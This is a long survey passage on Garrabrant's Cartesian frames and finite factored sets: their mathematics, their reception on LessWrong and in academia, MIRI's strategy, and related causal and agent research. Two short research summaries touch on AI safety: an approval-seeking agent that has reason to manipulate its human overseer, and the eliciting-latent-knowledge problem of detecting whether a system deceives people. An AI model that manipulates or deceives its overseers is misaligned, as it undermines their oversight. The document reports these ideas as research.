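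The dispute is then about what exactly the agent is choosing. Garrabrant thinks both theories answer this badly. If two people with similar psychology face the same dilemma, they share some of their reasoning but not all of it. He argues that the right event depends on how the decision is made, but he gives no procedure for finding it. The post also leaves out observations and does not provide the consistent model of Newcomb's problem that he had hoped for in 2021.

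A commenter doubted that real choices could ever be counterfactable. Almost everything in Earth's past may have influenced an event today, so the event would have to specify nearly the whole state of the world. One reply suggested taking as given everything that happened before the choice, such as the events before two prisoners were put in separate cells, which makes the histories much smaller. Other suggestions were to use a coarser model of the world or to treat counterfactability as a matter of degree. The last is probably necessary for real cases, but the theorem covers only exact counterfactability.

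Garrabrant ended with an application to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. He suggested that a system should add notes to its output until nothing else about how it produced the output matters for what people care about. A commenter objected that a complete record of the computation would meet this condition, yet people might still not know how to tell from it whether the system was deceiving them. Garrabrant agreed and said that people's understanding of the output, rather than the output itself, has to meet the condition, which leaves the hard part of the problem unsolved.

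The definition uses only histories and conditional orthogonality, so it could also be stated in Christiano's version of the framework, which uses noise variables instead of factors. Factored sets made the definition easy to state, and it explains why two decision theories disagree in some cases but not in others.

### Boundaries between agents and their surroundings

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch began a series of posts on boundaries, meaning roughly the causal separation between a region and its surroundings, as with a cell membrane, a person's skin, a firewall or a national border. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) defines them using Markov blankets, which are sets of variables that, once known, make the inside independent of the outside.

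At the end of the post, Critch says the definition is a "lot like a time-extended version of a Cartesian Frame", except that it divides Garrabrant's "agent" into a boundary and the "viscera" behind it. Chris Lakin's *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) quotes this comparison. The definition doesn't depend on frames, and Critch says that readers don't need to know about them to follow it.

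The compilation also covers the plans of David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, who hopes to make AI safe partly by having it respect the boundaries of people and other sentient beings. Dalrymple credited his optimism largely to Critch and Garrabrant's progress in formalizing boundaries, but a later explanation of his plan describes using Markov blankets. LessWrong lists Lakin's compilation under factored sets, although Lakin wrote that he only suspected a connection and had not looked into it.

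Garrabrant responded to Critch in *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022). In his terms, a boundary divides the objects in the world into those inside and those outside, while a frame divides the possible states of the world into two independent factors. Every boundary gives a frame, but some frames don't come from any boundary. In a world of two cells that each hold a bit, the only boundary separates one cell from the other, and it gives the first bit and the second bit as factors. The first bit and whether the bits match are also independent factors, but no boundary gives them.

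Garrabrant wants the more general notion because some of the agents he cares about have no natural physical boundary. For example, a gene, an idea or an algorithm can exist in many places at once. He expects such "informational organisms" to become more powerful relative to physical ones.

The post also weakens the assumption that had made Garrabrant dissatisfied with frames, that any agent option can occur with any environment option. In what he calls a thick frame, the inside and the outside overlap, and they need to be orthogonal only given the state of the overlap. For example, in a row of three cells, each 0 or 1, the inside could be the first two cells and the outside the last two. The inside and the outside each have four possible states, but only eight of the 16 pairs are possible, because the middle cell must have the same value in both. Given that value, the first and third cells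 can vary freely. Garrabrant presents this as a sketch and does not redo the theory of frames for it.

He also raised two doubts about factored sets. He had hoped to discover "the one true underlying factorization" of the world, but now thought it would not be that simple, because different agents may need factorizations that no single finer one contains. In a comment he added that the framework "does not have space for expressing the direction of entanglement". Orthogonality is symmetric, so when inside and outside are not orthogonal, the framework can show that they are connected but not which is acting on the other. The direction matters for boundaries because letting information out is different from letting influence in.

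When Critch suggested renaming Cartesian frames "Cartesian factorizations", Garrabrant declined, partly because he cared more about developing factored sets. After a workshop on boundaries in April 2024, the Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024) instead favoured double categorical systems theory, a framework from category theory for interacting systems, as a natural language for describing boundaries.

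### Work that shares a name or a tag

Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (2021) does not mention Cartesian frames, although its title suggests an application of them. Xu and Hubinger start from partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent receives incomplete information about a changing environment, then remove the reward and add internal states for the agent. Fixed channels carry observations in and actions out, so their model is a version of the older one that Garrabrant wanted frames to replace.

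They use it to distinguish agents by what they value. One agent might choose whichever action earns the most approval from a human overseer, which gives it a reason to manipulate the overseer. Another might aim to have the decision rule that earns the most approval, which gives it no such direct reason. Cartesian frames include neither internal states nor values, so they could not express this contrast without additions.

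The omission is still informative because Garrabrant gave Hubinger's work on myopia as an example of practical research that depends on such questions. Xu and Hubinger conclude that myopia might be necessary for safe agents. One problem they list with their approach is that the boundary between agent and environment is not real, but they did not use the framework that Garrabrant had published for such problems about six months earlier.

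One follow-up does build on frames. *Higher Dimension Cartesian Objects and Aligning Tiling* adapts Garrabrant's definitions to any number of parties, so that a situation with three agents becomes a three-dimensional table. Game theory already represents many-player games this way, so the post's addition is Garrabrant's vocabulary, which is meant to help with aligning AI systems that simulate agents. The post describes its own mathematics as "incredibly messy" and leaves refinement for later.

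*Pythia*, an essay by the LessWrong user plex, is listed under factored sets in LessWrong's index and dated 7 November 2025. It argues that agency is a kind of time travel, because an agent's predictions let a possible future affect what happens now, and that this process favours systems that seek power. The essay relies on Garrabrant only for the general idea that order in time can differ from order on a clock. When a reader objected to this use of the word "time", the reply pointed to existing explanations of factored sets without offering a new one. One could make the same argument using only the ordinary idea of a self-fulfilling prediction.

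### What frames leave out

Cartesian frames take as given an agent's ability to choose freely, which Garrabrant and colleagues call the most fundamental building block of the framework. The framework therefore can't explain what makes something an agent. For example, one can write down a frame for a river, with flooding and not flooding as its options. One can then use the framework to work out what the river controls, but not whether it makes sense to describe a river this way.

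Which choice is better in Newcomb's problem depends on how the modeller draws the frame. Garrabrant and colleagues use the problem to introduce frames, with two rows for taking one box or both and two columns for whether the closed box contains money. Taking both boxes is better in each column. But if the predictor never makes mistakes, two of the four worlds cannot occur. One could instead draw a frame with a single column, in which the closed box is full if the agent takes one box and empty if it takes both. Taking one box is then better. Both tables are valid Cartesian frames, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them. *Counterfactability* restates this difficulty as the problem of finding the right event to choose, but does not solve it.

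Frames also have no probabilities. In another example from the same paper, a driver chooses between roads, and the numbers show how much she likes each outcome:

| Road | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Countryside | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The driver can rule out the highway from the table, since the countryside road is better in any weather, but the table doesn't show whether to take the countryside road or the seaside road. To maximize expected value, the driver should take the seaside road only if the probability of sun is greater than the probability of cloud plus five times the probability of rain. Armstrong's weights could supply those probabilities, but none of the work described here combines them with Garrabrant's definitions of control and observation.

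The fixed set of possible worlds is a deeper problem because of logical uncertainty. Garrabrant argues for frames over physical boundaries partly because of agents such as algorithms. But an algorithm's code determines its output on a given input. A frame that lets the algorithm choose between two outputs must therefore include a world where it gives an output that its code does not produce, which is logically impossible. Factored sets also begin with a set of possibilities, so they do not remove the problem. In 2022, Garrabrant still described logical uncertainty and decision theory as attempts to take concepts that people understand for physical organisms and extend them to informational ones.

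As of July 2026, LessWrong's index of posts on factored sets lists two from 2025 and none from 2026. The two are *Pythia* and Mayer's announcement of his paper on structural independence. The paper extends the probability theory but doesn't address choice or logical uncertainty. A wider search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that removes any of these limits from Cartesian frames.

That search did find *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026), which concerns a similar problem in current AI systems. In agents built on language models, a trained model produces text, and separate software turns that text into actions such as running code. The paper calls this arrangement Cartesian agency. It argues that the split makes agents easier to build and govern but can create bottlenecks and make them sensitive to how the parts connect. The alternatives it considers include more limited services and agents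 that integrate prediction with control.

A Cartesian frame could describe part of this. Suppose the software can either carry out or refuse a model's request to delete a file, and never deletes one unasked. The model by itself can prevent the deletion but cannot force it. The model and the software together can do both, so they control whether the file is deleted. This description makes precise how control depends on where one draws the agent's boundary, but it doesn't show how reliable either part is or which arrangement is safer.

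## Explanation and use within the alignment community

LessWrong readers gave both frameworks plenty of attention at launch, but much less to the technical posts that followed. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* has 155 points on GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong. In GreaterWrong's archive for November 2020, a technical post from the same sequence on ways of combining frames has 34 points, and the closing post, on time, has 48. Points are the sum of readers' votes, weighted toward established users. A high total means readers approved of a post, though they may never have used its ideas.

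Factored sets followed the same pattern. In July 2026, the transcript of Garrabrant's first talk on the framework had 157 points and 97 comments on LessWrong. His six later posts setting out the definitions and proofs had between 21 and 36 points each, and 21 comments in total. Much of the discussion under the talk was Garrabrant answering questions. He wrote 34 of the 70 comments on the Alignment Forum's copy, and 17 other people wrote the rest.

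### Posts on factored sets

The 29 posts in the index divide as follows by year and main purpose:

| Purpose | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant's presentation of the framework | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Further theory | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Explanation | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Question | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Passing mention | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
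| All posts | 15 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 29 |

The index had no posts from the first half of 2026. "Further theory" covers *Counterfactability*, the posts on infinite sets by Diffractor and Mayer, and Bostock's translations into Bayes nets. The passing mentions are Lakin's compilation on boundaries and *Pythia*. Some posts could go in more than one row; Mayer's 2023 reformulation, for example, is partly an explanation.

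Fourteen people wrote these posts. Garrabrant wrote or co-wrote ten, Mayer five, Filan three, Bostock two, and the other ten people one each. Garrabrant's last post in the index was in November 2022. Mayer wrote five of the eleven posts since then, so the later technical activity depends heavily on one person.

The three questions are the closest thing to attempts by newcomers to use the framework. One, from November 2021, is about whether factored sets can help explain how to update everyday beliefs. The other two are van Merwijk's question about interventions and Reber's about learning causal variables from raw data. The three have between two and eight points each and six comments in total. The threads would have given little help to anyone hoping to apply the framework to their own problem.

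The index is an imperfect measure because it includes only tagged posts. It omits Garrabrant's *Saving Time* and *Boundaries vs Frames*, for example. It also leaves out comments, private conversations and papers that nobody announced on the site, but it does include the two passing mentions. In December 2025, LessWrong's tag page for Garrabrant's framework still had no introductory text, only a list of posts.

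### Introductions and worked examples

Garrabrant and others at first put considerable effort into teaching Cartesian frames. MIRI's *October 2020 Newsletter* (2020) advertised an online talk and four Sundays of office hours. It also quoted his summary of the framework as applying "reasoning like Pearl's to objects like game theory's", with a motivation like Hutter's. Garrabrant asked which facts depend on which, as Pearl does, but about game theory's tables of strategies and outcomes. He wanted to understand agents in general, as Hutter did with AIXI.

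Diffractor ran a reading group on the sequence. Another reader encoded an example in an experimental theorem prover and suggested that the program might be able to check some proofs about frames. A LessWrong moderator featured the introduction within three days of its publication, when most of the sequence had yet to appear, and expected the finished sequence to join a list of all-time favourites.

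Diffractor was involved the longest, from the reading group that began in October 2020 to Diffractor's September 2021 post on extending factored sets to infinitely many factors.

The longest introductions to factored sets came out within five weeks of the talk. Filan, who then worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, published his interview on 24 June 2021. He warned that it assumed more background than other episodes of his podcast, and advised listeners to read or watch an explanation of the mathematics first. The interview is therefore most useful for explaining why someone would want the definitions.

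Filan illustrated a factorization using the points on a plane. The question "what is the horizontal coordinate?" divides the plane into vertical lines, and "what is the vertical coordinate?" divides it into horizontal lines. Any vertical line crosses any horizontal line at exactly one point, so the answers to the two questions together identify a single point. A plane has infinitely many points, so it is not a *finite* factored set, but it shows how the factors fit together. Garrabrant added that he uses the letter B for the list of factors because the list works like a basis, the set of directions used to build a coordinate system.

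Garrabrant also explained his disagreement with Pearl more plainly than in the talk. In a causal graph, one can ask whether a variable Y depends on X or on an exact copy of X. Garrabrant considered this question meaningless because he held that a variable is nothing more than its information content, and X and its copy contain the same information. He called this position "variable non-realism" and thought it was probably the biggest philosophical difference between the two frameworks.

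In the interview, Garrabrant also explained how factored sets were meant to help with Newcomb's problem. He said that when the player can't see the prediction, there is no real loop, only a conflict with the order of events in clock time.

In the harder case, the player can also simulate the predictor, see predictions of the player's own action, and then do the opposite. Garrabrant answered that the player cannot hold a complete simulation of the player's own reasoning, because that simulation would have to fit inside the reasoning it describes. Any prediction the player can inspect must therefore leave out some detail, and this coarser description of the action can come before the action without creating a loop. Garrabrant did not work this informal argument out as a model in the interview, but it shows why he cared so much about representing the same thing at several levels of detail.

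Bensinger and Garrabrant posted an annotated transcript of the LessWrong version of the talk three days after the interview. It takes about 51 minutes to read, roughly twice as long as the original transcript. In July 2026 it had 30 points and no comments.

Shorter pieces received more points. Filan's two worked examples of conditional orthogonality, published on 6 and 7 July, take five and two minutes to read and have 56 and 47 points. Garrabrant's formal post on the subject, published on 9 July, has 29. Because the examples came first, readers following the sequence could work through one before reaching the general definition.

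Readers also improved the presentation in the comments under the talk. Christiano's restatement in terms of noise variables received the most votes of any comment. Michael Cohen suggested calling an element's answers to all the factors its "signature", since they identify it uniquely, and Garrabrant liked the idea. Another reader noticed that the talk mistakenly described a question as orthogonal to itself, and Garrabrant agreed to correct it. Rohin Shah summarized the framework for the *Alignment Newsletter* in September, and Kehrenberg's toy examples followed in March 2022.

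The most popular explanation is *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, an illustrated introduction that Magdalena Wache published on 11 December 2022, a year and a half after the talk. It takes 12 minutes to read, half as long as the talk. Nine days after publication it had 148 points, more than the talk's 137. By July 2026 it had 189 points and 35 comments, while the talk had 157 points.

The original presentation evidently left many readers still wanting an accessible introduction. Wache later wrote most of the 2024 paper on factored space models, but the post's popularity otherwise led to little visible activity. The index has 19 posts from the year and a half up to and including Wache's, and ten from the three years after it, none of which is mainly an introduction. People who already know causal graphs can now start from the 2024 paper, which compares the two approaches directly.

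### Two retrospective reviews

Each winter, LessWrong users nominate, review and vote on posts that are roughly one to two years old. This makes the annual review a better test of lasting value than the points a post collects in its first week. Both of Garrabrant's main posts went through the annual review, but each has only one written review. Both reviewers help run LessWrong, so they are not a representative sample of its readers.

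In *Ben Pace's Controversial Picks for the 2020 Review*, Pace listed *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* among posts he considered underrated. He rated it +9, the highest possible score, because it had given him "a new philosophical perspective on my life". After failing to understand the mathematics on his first few readings, he made sense of it once he had seen some examples and thought about them.

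Pace took from the post a way of thinking about having more or less agency, by asking which facts about the world he could force to be true. The more he treated constraints as things he could fight to change, rather than treating things as bound to happen, the more power he had over them. He connected this with one of his own essays, about whether people see their environment as something they can act on. He added that people have no agency over a fact they cannot imagine being false.

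That last remark follows from Garrabrant's definition of control, since no option can prevent a fact that holds in every world in the frame. The converse is false, because the umbrella carrier's frame includes both rainy and dry worlds, yet the carrier has no control over the rain. Control in a Cartesian frame requires imagining that a constraint could be different, but it also requires an option that changes the constraint. Pace's advice to challenge constraints may be good, but the mathematics supports only part of it.

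The review is evidence that the framework changed how someone thinks, which is the aim of deconfusion. But Pace used it to reflect on his own life and did not describe using it in research. He also wrote that he had forgotten the core concepts by the time of the early vote, and he raised his rating only when he returned to the post to review it. He called agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason, "a pipe-dream at the minute" as a route to aligning AI, though he was happy to put resources into it when it gained traction.

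Oliver Habryka, who leads LessWrong's team, reviewed the factored sets talk. He had thought "a good amount" about the framework over the previous year or two, but he kept returning to Pearl's causal diagrams as his main way of thinking about the world and was "not really sure why".

Habryka suspected that part of the reason was presentation. Garrabrant had told his audience that he would begin with a combinatorics talk because he was trained in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging finite structures. Habryka particularly dislikes combinatorics. Garrabrant replied by recommending another post, which he thought was underrated, on how to translate between factored sets and causal graphs.

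The reply may help someone who thinks in graphs understand the framework, but it does not give them a reason to switch to it. Garrabrant had told Filan that he could usually explain a new insight quickly to people at MIRI and to many others in AI safety, because they shared so much background. Habryka had that background and had spent time on the subject, so his experience is more informative than a casual reader's indifference would be, though he is only one person.

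### How the posts placed

Voters were more favourable than Habryka's review alone would suggest. LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* reports that 238 people voted and that 149 of the 452 nominated posts had at least one review. *Finite Factored Sets* came 24th, one place ahead of *Selection Theorems*, which proposed another research programme on agents. *Saving Time* came 59th. Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, another highly mathematical work on the foundations of agency, came 51st.

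*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* appears to have finished in the top 50 of LessWrong's 2020 Review, though its exact rank is harder to establish. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* reports that 211 users voted on 121 posts, out of 400 nominated. A file in the site's source code, *reviewWinnerCategories.ts*, lists both the frames introduction and the factored sets talk among the winning posts, without ranks. *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* explains that the site's page of winners contains the top 50 posts from each annual review.

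In the 2020 review, LessWrong asked voters which posts made a significant intellectual contribution, not whether they used the ideas themselves. A reader could reasonably vote for factored sets as an original piece of mathematics and, like Habryka, go on thinking in causal graphs. The talk was the only post in the July 2026 index with a review. Wache's introduction had none, despite its higher score.

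The votes show that a decent-sized group admired the work, but Garrabrant's test for frames was whether such a group would find them natural to use. Pace's review describes one person who found the central idea useful, which is well short of meeting that test.

### Researchers and MIRI's priorities

A research community can also stay small because few people are paid to join it. MIRI employed Garrabrant while he developed both frameworks, but he did most of the work alone. In 2020 he hoped to find collaborators and build an ecosystem of routine research around frames. By June 2021 he had told Filan that a year of thinking mostly by himself had been good for him. He had found that working with others tempted him to average his opinions with theirs, which dampened his own ideas. He thought he might return to more collaborative work later.

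At that point he was spending much of his time on how to present factored sets. He wanted to make them a basic tool that people could use "without thinking about it too much", and hoped they might affect how researchers infer causal structure from data. He did not regard the presentation as the interesting part of the research. He had done much of the interesting part in late 2020, while working out what was missing from Cartesian frames.

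The frameworks also came from MIRI's agent foundations research, which was no longer its main focus. MIRI had concentrated on this research from 2013, but between 2017 and 2020 it focused mainly on more engineering-heavy projects. When those projects largely failed, it did not make agent foundations its main effort again. In 2021 and 2022 it supported both programmes on a smaller scale while it looked for more promising plans.

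MIRI changed direction again in 2023 and explained the change publicly in early 2024. Its top priority became policy, specifically an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. Its second priority was communications, largely in support of that goal. MIRI said it would continue to fund a range of research, including technical alignment work, but expected research to rank third.

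The main reason was that MIRI had become more pessimistic that technical research could succeed before such systems arrived. In an autumn 2023 poll of most of its researchers, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, was nine years away. The public and policymakers had also taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI also judged that the whole field, itself included, had made little technical progress compared with what was needed.

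That judgement covered far more than Garrabrant's work, so it can't count as a verdict on frames or factored sets specifically. It still matters for research of this kind, which may take decades to produce useful results. An organization that expects to have about nine years has good reason to fund other things, even if it thinks the mathematics is sound.

One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new order of priorities and argued that research would be MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. But this person wanted the research to focus on supporting regulation, for example through safety standards, and thought MIRI's experience in agent foundations could provide theoretical frameworks for that. Neither position gave much priority to developing factored sets for their own sake.

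Most of the drop in posts after 2021 came before MIRI changed its strategy, so the change does not explain it. The number of tagged posts fell from 15 to four in 2022, and Garrabrant's last one appeared before the year MIRI changed course. He remained involved after the change and co-wrote the 2024 paper on factored space models, but by then Mayer and Wache were doing much of the work of developing and explaining the framework.

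## Uptake in mathematics, causal inference and philosophy

The clearest trace of either framework outside the alignment community is an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which mathematicians use to check whether a sequence has appeared before. Garrabrant submitted *The number of factorizations of an n-element set* (Garrabrant, 2021) on 30 April 2021, eleven days before his talk at the Topos Institute. It is sequence A338681 and begins 1, 1, 1, 4, 1, 61, 1, 1681.

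### Counting factorizations

Each element of a factored set corresponds to a unique combination of parts, one from each factor, so the size of the set is the product of the numbers of parts in its factors. Because 5 is prime, a set of five elements can be factored only as a single factor with five parts.

A set of four elements has four factorizations. One has a single factor with four parts, and the other three have two factors with two parts each. In those three, each part of one factor shares exactly one element with each part of the other, so every part has two elements. Four elements split into two pairs in three ways, and any two of these splits form a factorization.

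A factorization of a six-element set has either one factor with six parts or two factors, one with two parts and one with three. In the two-factor case, there are ten ways to split the set into two groups of three. The other factor must then consist of three pairs, each with one member from each group, and there are six ways to form these pairs. This gives 60 factorizations, and the single-factor case brings the total to 61.

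The entry by Garrabrant (2021) also has a general formula, which is easiest to understand with a grid. Six elements can fill a grid of two rows and three columns in 6! = 720 ways. The rows are the parts of one factor and the columns those of the other. Reordering the rows or the columns leaves both factors unchanged, so the formula divides by 2! × 3! = 12. If several sides of the grid have the same length, it also divides by the number of ways to exchange them.

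| Elements | Parts in each factor | Factorizations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | |
| 4 | 2 and 2 | 4! / (2! × 2! × 2!) = 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | |
| 6 | 2 and 3 | 6! / (2! × 3!) = 60 | 61 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | |
| 8 | 2 and 4 | 8! / (2! × 4!) = 840 | |
| 8 | 2, 2 and 2 | 8! / (2! × 2! × 2! × 3!) = 840 | 1,681 |

Two other contributors to the encyclopedia worked on the entry. Andrew Howroyd added a recursive formula and a program on the day of the Topos talk, and Jean-François Alcover adapted the program for another language on 29 May. The entry has not changed since.

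In his review of frames, Pace found it hard to believe that so simple an idea was new. The sequence had been missing from the encyclopedia because nobody had submitted it, but people may have used the idea under another name. Statisticians do something very similar when they plan a factorial experiment. Testing each of two doses with each of three diets takes six runs, and dose and diet factor the set of runs. The encyclopedia already had the most closely related sequences, which count the partitions of a set and the ways to write n as a product. Whether the count is new has little bearing on the value of the theory, because the fundamental theorem does not depend on the count.

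### The Topos talk and computer-checked proofs

The Topos talk introduced factored sets to mathematicians who work on category theory and its applications, and David Spivak, a founder of the institute, asked questions. Garrabrant's slides called Pearl's approach to causal inference "really really awesome" but also "cheating", because the phrase "given a collection of variables" hides much of the work. They then matched Pearl's concepts with Garrabrant's own, row by row. The last row listed "Many Many Applications" for both, although Pearl's approach had already been used for decades in statistics and the sciences, while the applications of factored sets were only predicted.

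An invitation and some questions are evidence of interest, which is a much weaker form of uptake than use. When the institute needed a language for boundaries in 2024, it preferred double categorical systems theory.

Ramana Kumar began to formalise Cartesian frames in higher-order logic, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Kumar soon ran into a problem because the formalisation required the objects of a category to form a set, and Garrabrant's category of all frames over a set of worlds W has too many objects to form one.

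They cannot form one if the definition allows frames of any size:

1. Suppose that all the frames over W form a set, and call it C.
2. Any subset of C can serve as the agent's options in some frame. The environment doesn't matter, so it can be empty.
3. Different subsets give different frames, so C has at least as many members as it has subsets.
4. Cantor's theorem rules this out, because every set has more subsets than members.

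Ordinary category theory avoids the contradiction by letting the objects form a collection too large to be a set, which is awkward in higher-order logic. Kumar therefore asked whether the theory would lose much if it covered only finite frames. The restriction fits the theory's constructions. For example, one construction builds a new frame whose options are the morphisms between two given frames. If each given frame has two agent options and two environment options, there are at most 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of maps, so the new frame is finite too.

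Garrabrant replied that little would be lost, since he had mostly imagined finite cases himself. He expected infinite frames to matter only if someone extended the theory to agents that randomize, who have a continuous range of strategies. Kumar had not found a compelling infinite example either. Neither mentioned a completed formalisation in their exchange, and it is unclear whether Kumar finished one. The attempt still showed that the full definition needs more care about size than its matrix form suggests.

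### Philosophers and university researchers

In a 2021 paper with Garrabrant, Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild rewrote the theory of frames for philosophers and connected it to existing debates much more thoroughly than the forum posts had. The paper proposes applying frames to the evolution of language, as well as to group rationality and Savage's problem. To study how a language with meaningful parts could arise, philosophers simulate groups of simple agents that learn to signal to one another. Some of these models describe a community of learners and others a single learner. Frames can treat the community as one agent made of subagents, which might justify moving from one kind of model to the other.

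The paper contains no such analysis. It expresses confidence "that readers will see the utility of the framework for themselves". Philosophers therefore had to learn the new algebra before they had seen it answer a question they already cared about.

University researchers co-wrote the 2024 paper on factored space models. Leon Lang was at the University of Amsterdam, and Holger Dell was at Goethe University Frankfurt and the IT University of Copenhagen. The other four authors all listed MIRI as an affiliation, two of them alongside another. Academics have therefore given the theory some scrutiny, both in this paper and in Mayer's thesis at Bonn. But they were working on the theory itself, so this is not evidence that anyone adopted it for another purpose.

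### A search for citations

Four papers present the frameworks: the two from 2021, the one on factored space models, and Mayer's on structural independence. All four are on the preprint server arXiv, and none of the manuscripts names a journal or conference. A reader can repeat the following searches, which matched meaning as well as exact words:

- "Finite factored sets Garrabrant temporal inference" returned only the 2021 paper by Garrabrant. A longer search for work that cites it added only the paper on factored space models.
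- "Cartesian frames Garrabrant agent environment Chu space" returned only the 2021 paper on frames.

These searches did not use a citation index and would miss philosophy published only in journals or books. They also missed at least one relevant paper, *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024), which uses Cartesian frames and came up only in a separate search. The results are therefore better evidence that there are few relevant papers than that there are none.

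That paper is also the only one found in which people outside Garrabrant's circle use either framework rather than just mention it. It concerns AI safety, so it does not count as uptake by another field. It contains the same many-agent construction as the earlier forum post on higher-dimensional Cartesian objects and adds a notion called manageability. An agent can manage a fact at certainty θ if it can force the fact when other agents behave in a particular way, and it expects that behavior with certainty θ. Suppose a motion needs two votes out of three. No member can force it alone, but a member who is 95% certain that a colleague will vote for it can manage it at θ = 0.95.

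Manageability adds a probability, which Garrabrant's frames lack. The definitions are loose, however. The new object lists only agents, but the condition for control refers to an environment E, which readers must interpret as the other agents' combined choices. According to a footnote, frames could already represent many agents through sums and products, but the new notation is simpler to implement.

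### Independent work on causation

Researchers outside this circle also work on the problems that factored sets address. *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks* (2025) warns that deterministic relations can make a causal graph misrepresent the independences in data, which is also the starting point of the 2024 paper on factored space models. It points to two remedies other than factored sets. One is mixed networks, which Mateescu and Dechter introduced in 2008 to combine probabilistic and deterministic relations. The other is a 2024 method by Chen and Darwiche that removes certain variables that are functions of others without changing which causal effects an analyst can work out. In a study of heart disease, for instance, body mass index follows from height and weight, so the analyst might be able to drop it.

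*Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025) comes closer to Garrabrant's mathematics. It studies when a probability distribution could have arisen from a given arrangement of independent mechanisms, and relates this to models in which background variables determine everything else, as factors do in a factored space. But it keeps Pearl's interventions, which factored space models lack.

*Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) extends Pearl's theory in a different direction. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though it would have broken anyway. Beckers simplifies the model by removing Billy's influence and leaving open what happens to the bottle if Suzy's rock does not hit it. In the simplified model, the bottle might have survived without her throw,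 so her throw counts as a cause.

This approach conflicts with the factors built from a causal graph, which fix in advance how each variable would respond to its causes. Beckers argues that models need not assume these responses are fixed. A researcher who agrees has a reason to avoid translating the graph into factors, however well the translation handles independence.

Garrabrant's best-known example, which orders two bits causally by testing whether X is independent of X xor Y, also has a partial precedent. Garrabrant and colleagues cite an earlier method that infers causal direction from independences between functions of variables. They point out that it covers only two binary variables and offers no general way to represent such independences, so the general theory is their contribution.

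### Independent work on agents

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) shares a starting point with *Cartesian Frames*. It argues that whether a system has agency depends on a reference frame, meaning a set of prior commitments about matters such as where the system ends and whether it is really pursuing a goal. The argument is purely philosophical, and the paper leaves a mathematical construction of reference frames to future work. Cartesian frames could supply only part of that construction. They can be used to compare different boundaries, but they do not represent goals and they assume that the agent can choose.

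Several recent papers use category theory, but not Cartesian frames, to describe AI agents. In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) aim to compare agent designs, including AIXI. Their 97 references include work by Spivak and work on the theory of systems that the Topos Institute preferred for boundaries, but nothing by Garrabrant or on Cartesian frames. They cite Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on *Embedded Agency*, but for work on a different cognitive architecture.

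The omission is understandable. De los Riscos and colleagues study how the parts of an agent fit together. They compare an agent's architecture to a car assembly line, where the axle must go on before the wheels whether a person or a robot tightens the bolts. A frame describes what the agent can bring about and leaves out its parts.

In *Categorical Foundations of AI Agents* (2026), Wang likewise studies the order in which the steps of a language model and of an agent's workflow can run. None of the paper's 19 references is to Garrabrant's work. Most are to agent software, language model research, and Wang's own algebra of concurrent processes.

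*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses a competing vocabulary. It describes an agent's interface as one of Spivak's polynomial functors, which lists the agent's possible outputs and, for each output, the inputs the agent can then receive. For example, a program might either ask a yes-or-no question, which has two possible replies, or report that it has finished, which can only be acknowledged. Its interface is y² + y, where each term stands for an output and the exponent is the number of inputs that can follow.

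Someone building software agents needs to know each component's inputs and outputs, since the components must fit together. Garrabrant chose to derive inputs and outputs from something more basic, which is more ambitious but gives an engineer less to start with.

### Why so few people took them up

Publication on a forum probably explains some of the difference in reach, at least for frames. The 2021 frames paper presents only a fragment of the theory and refers readers to the AI Alignment Forum for the rest. But the factored sets paper of the same month is nearly identical to the forum sequence, so outsiders could read the whole theory in a standard format. If the forum had been the main obstacle, factored sets should have spread noticeably further than frames, and the searches found no sign of this.

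Unfamiliar vocabulary better explains the limited uptake in the early years. Causal researchers work with random variables and graphs, while Garrabrant wrote in terms of partitions and factors. "Cartesian frame" also has an unrelated meaning in robotics and geometry, which makes the work harder to find. The papers on factored space models and structural independence removed much of this difficulty, but they date only from December 2024. Mayer expects the theory to lead to better statistical methods for causal discovery, but two years is a short time to develop and test them.

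Competition from existing frameworks and limited practical gain probably matter more. Researchers who study causation at several levels of detail already have the causal abstraction framework and have applied it to neural networks. Those who estimate treatment effects need interventions, which factored space models do not provide. Mathematicians who want to describe interacting systems can use Spivak's polynomials or double categories, which have established communities and a growing literature. Each group would have to give up familiar tools to adopt Garrabrant's framework before anyone had shown that it solves one of their problems better.

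## The disputes: machine learning and deconfusion

Most advanced AI systems are neural networks, which learn from data. Nobody writes down the rules they follow, so much safety research tries to work out what a trained network is doing. Neither Cartesian frames nor factored sets provide a procedure for finding out facts about a given network. Critics who care about today's systems consider that reason enough to pursue other approaches. Others doubt that making concepts clearer counts as progress unless it leads to further results.

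### Frames and neural networks

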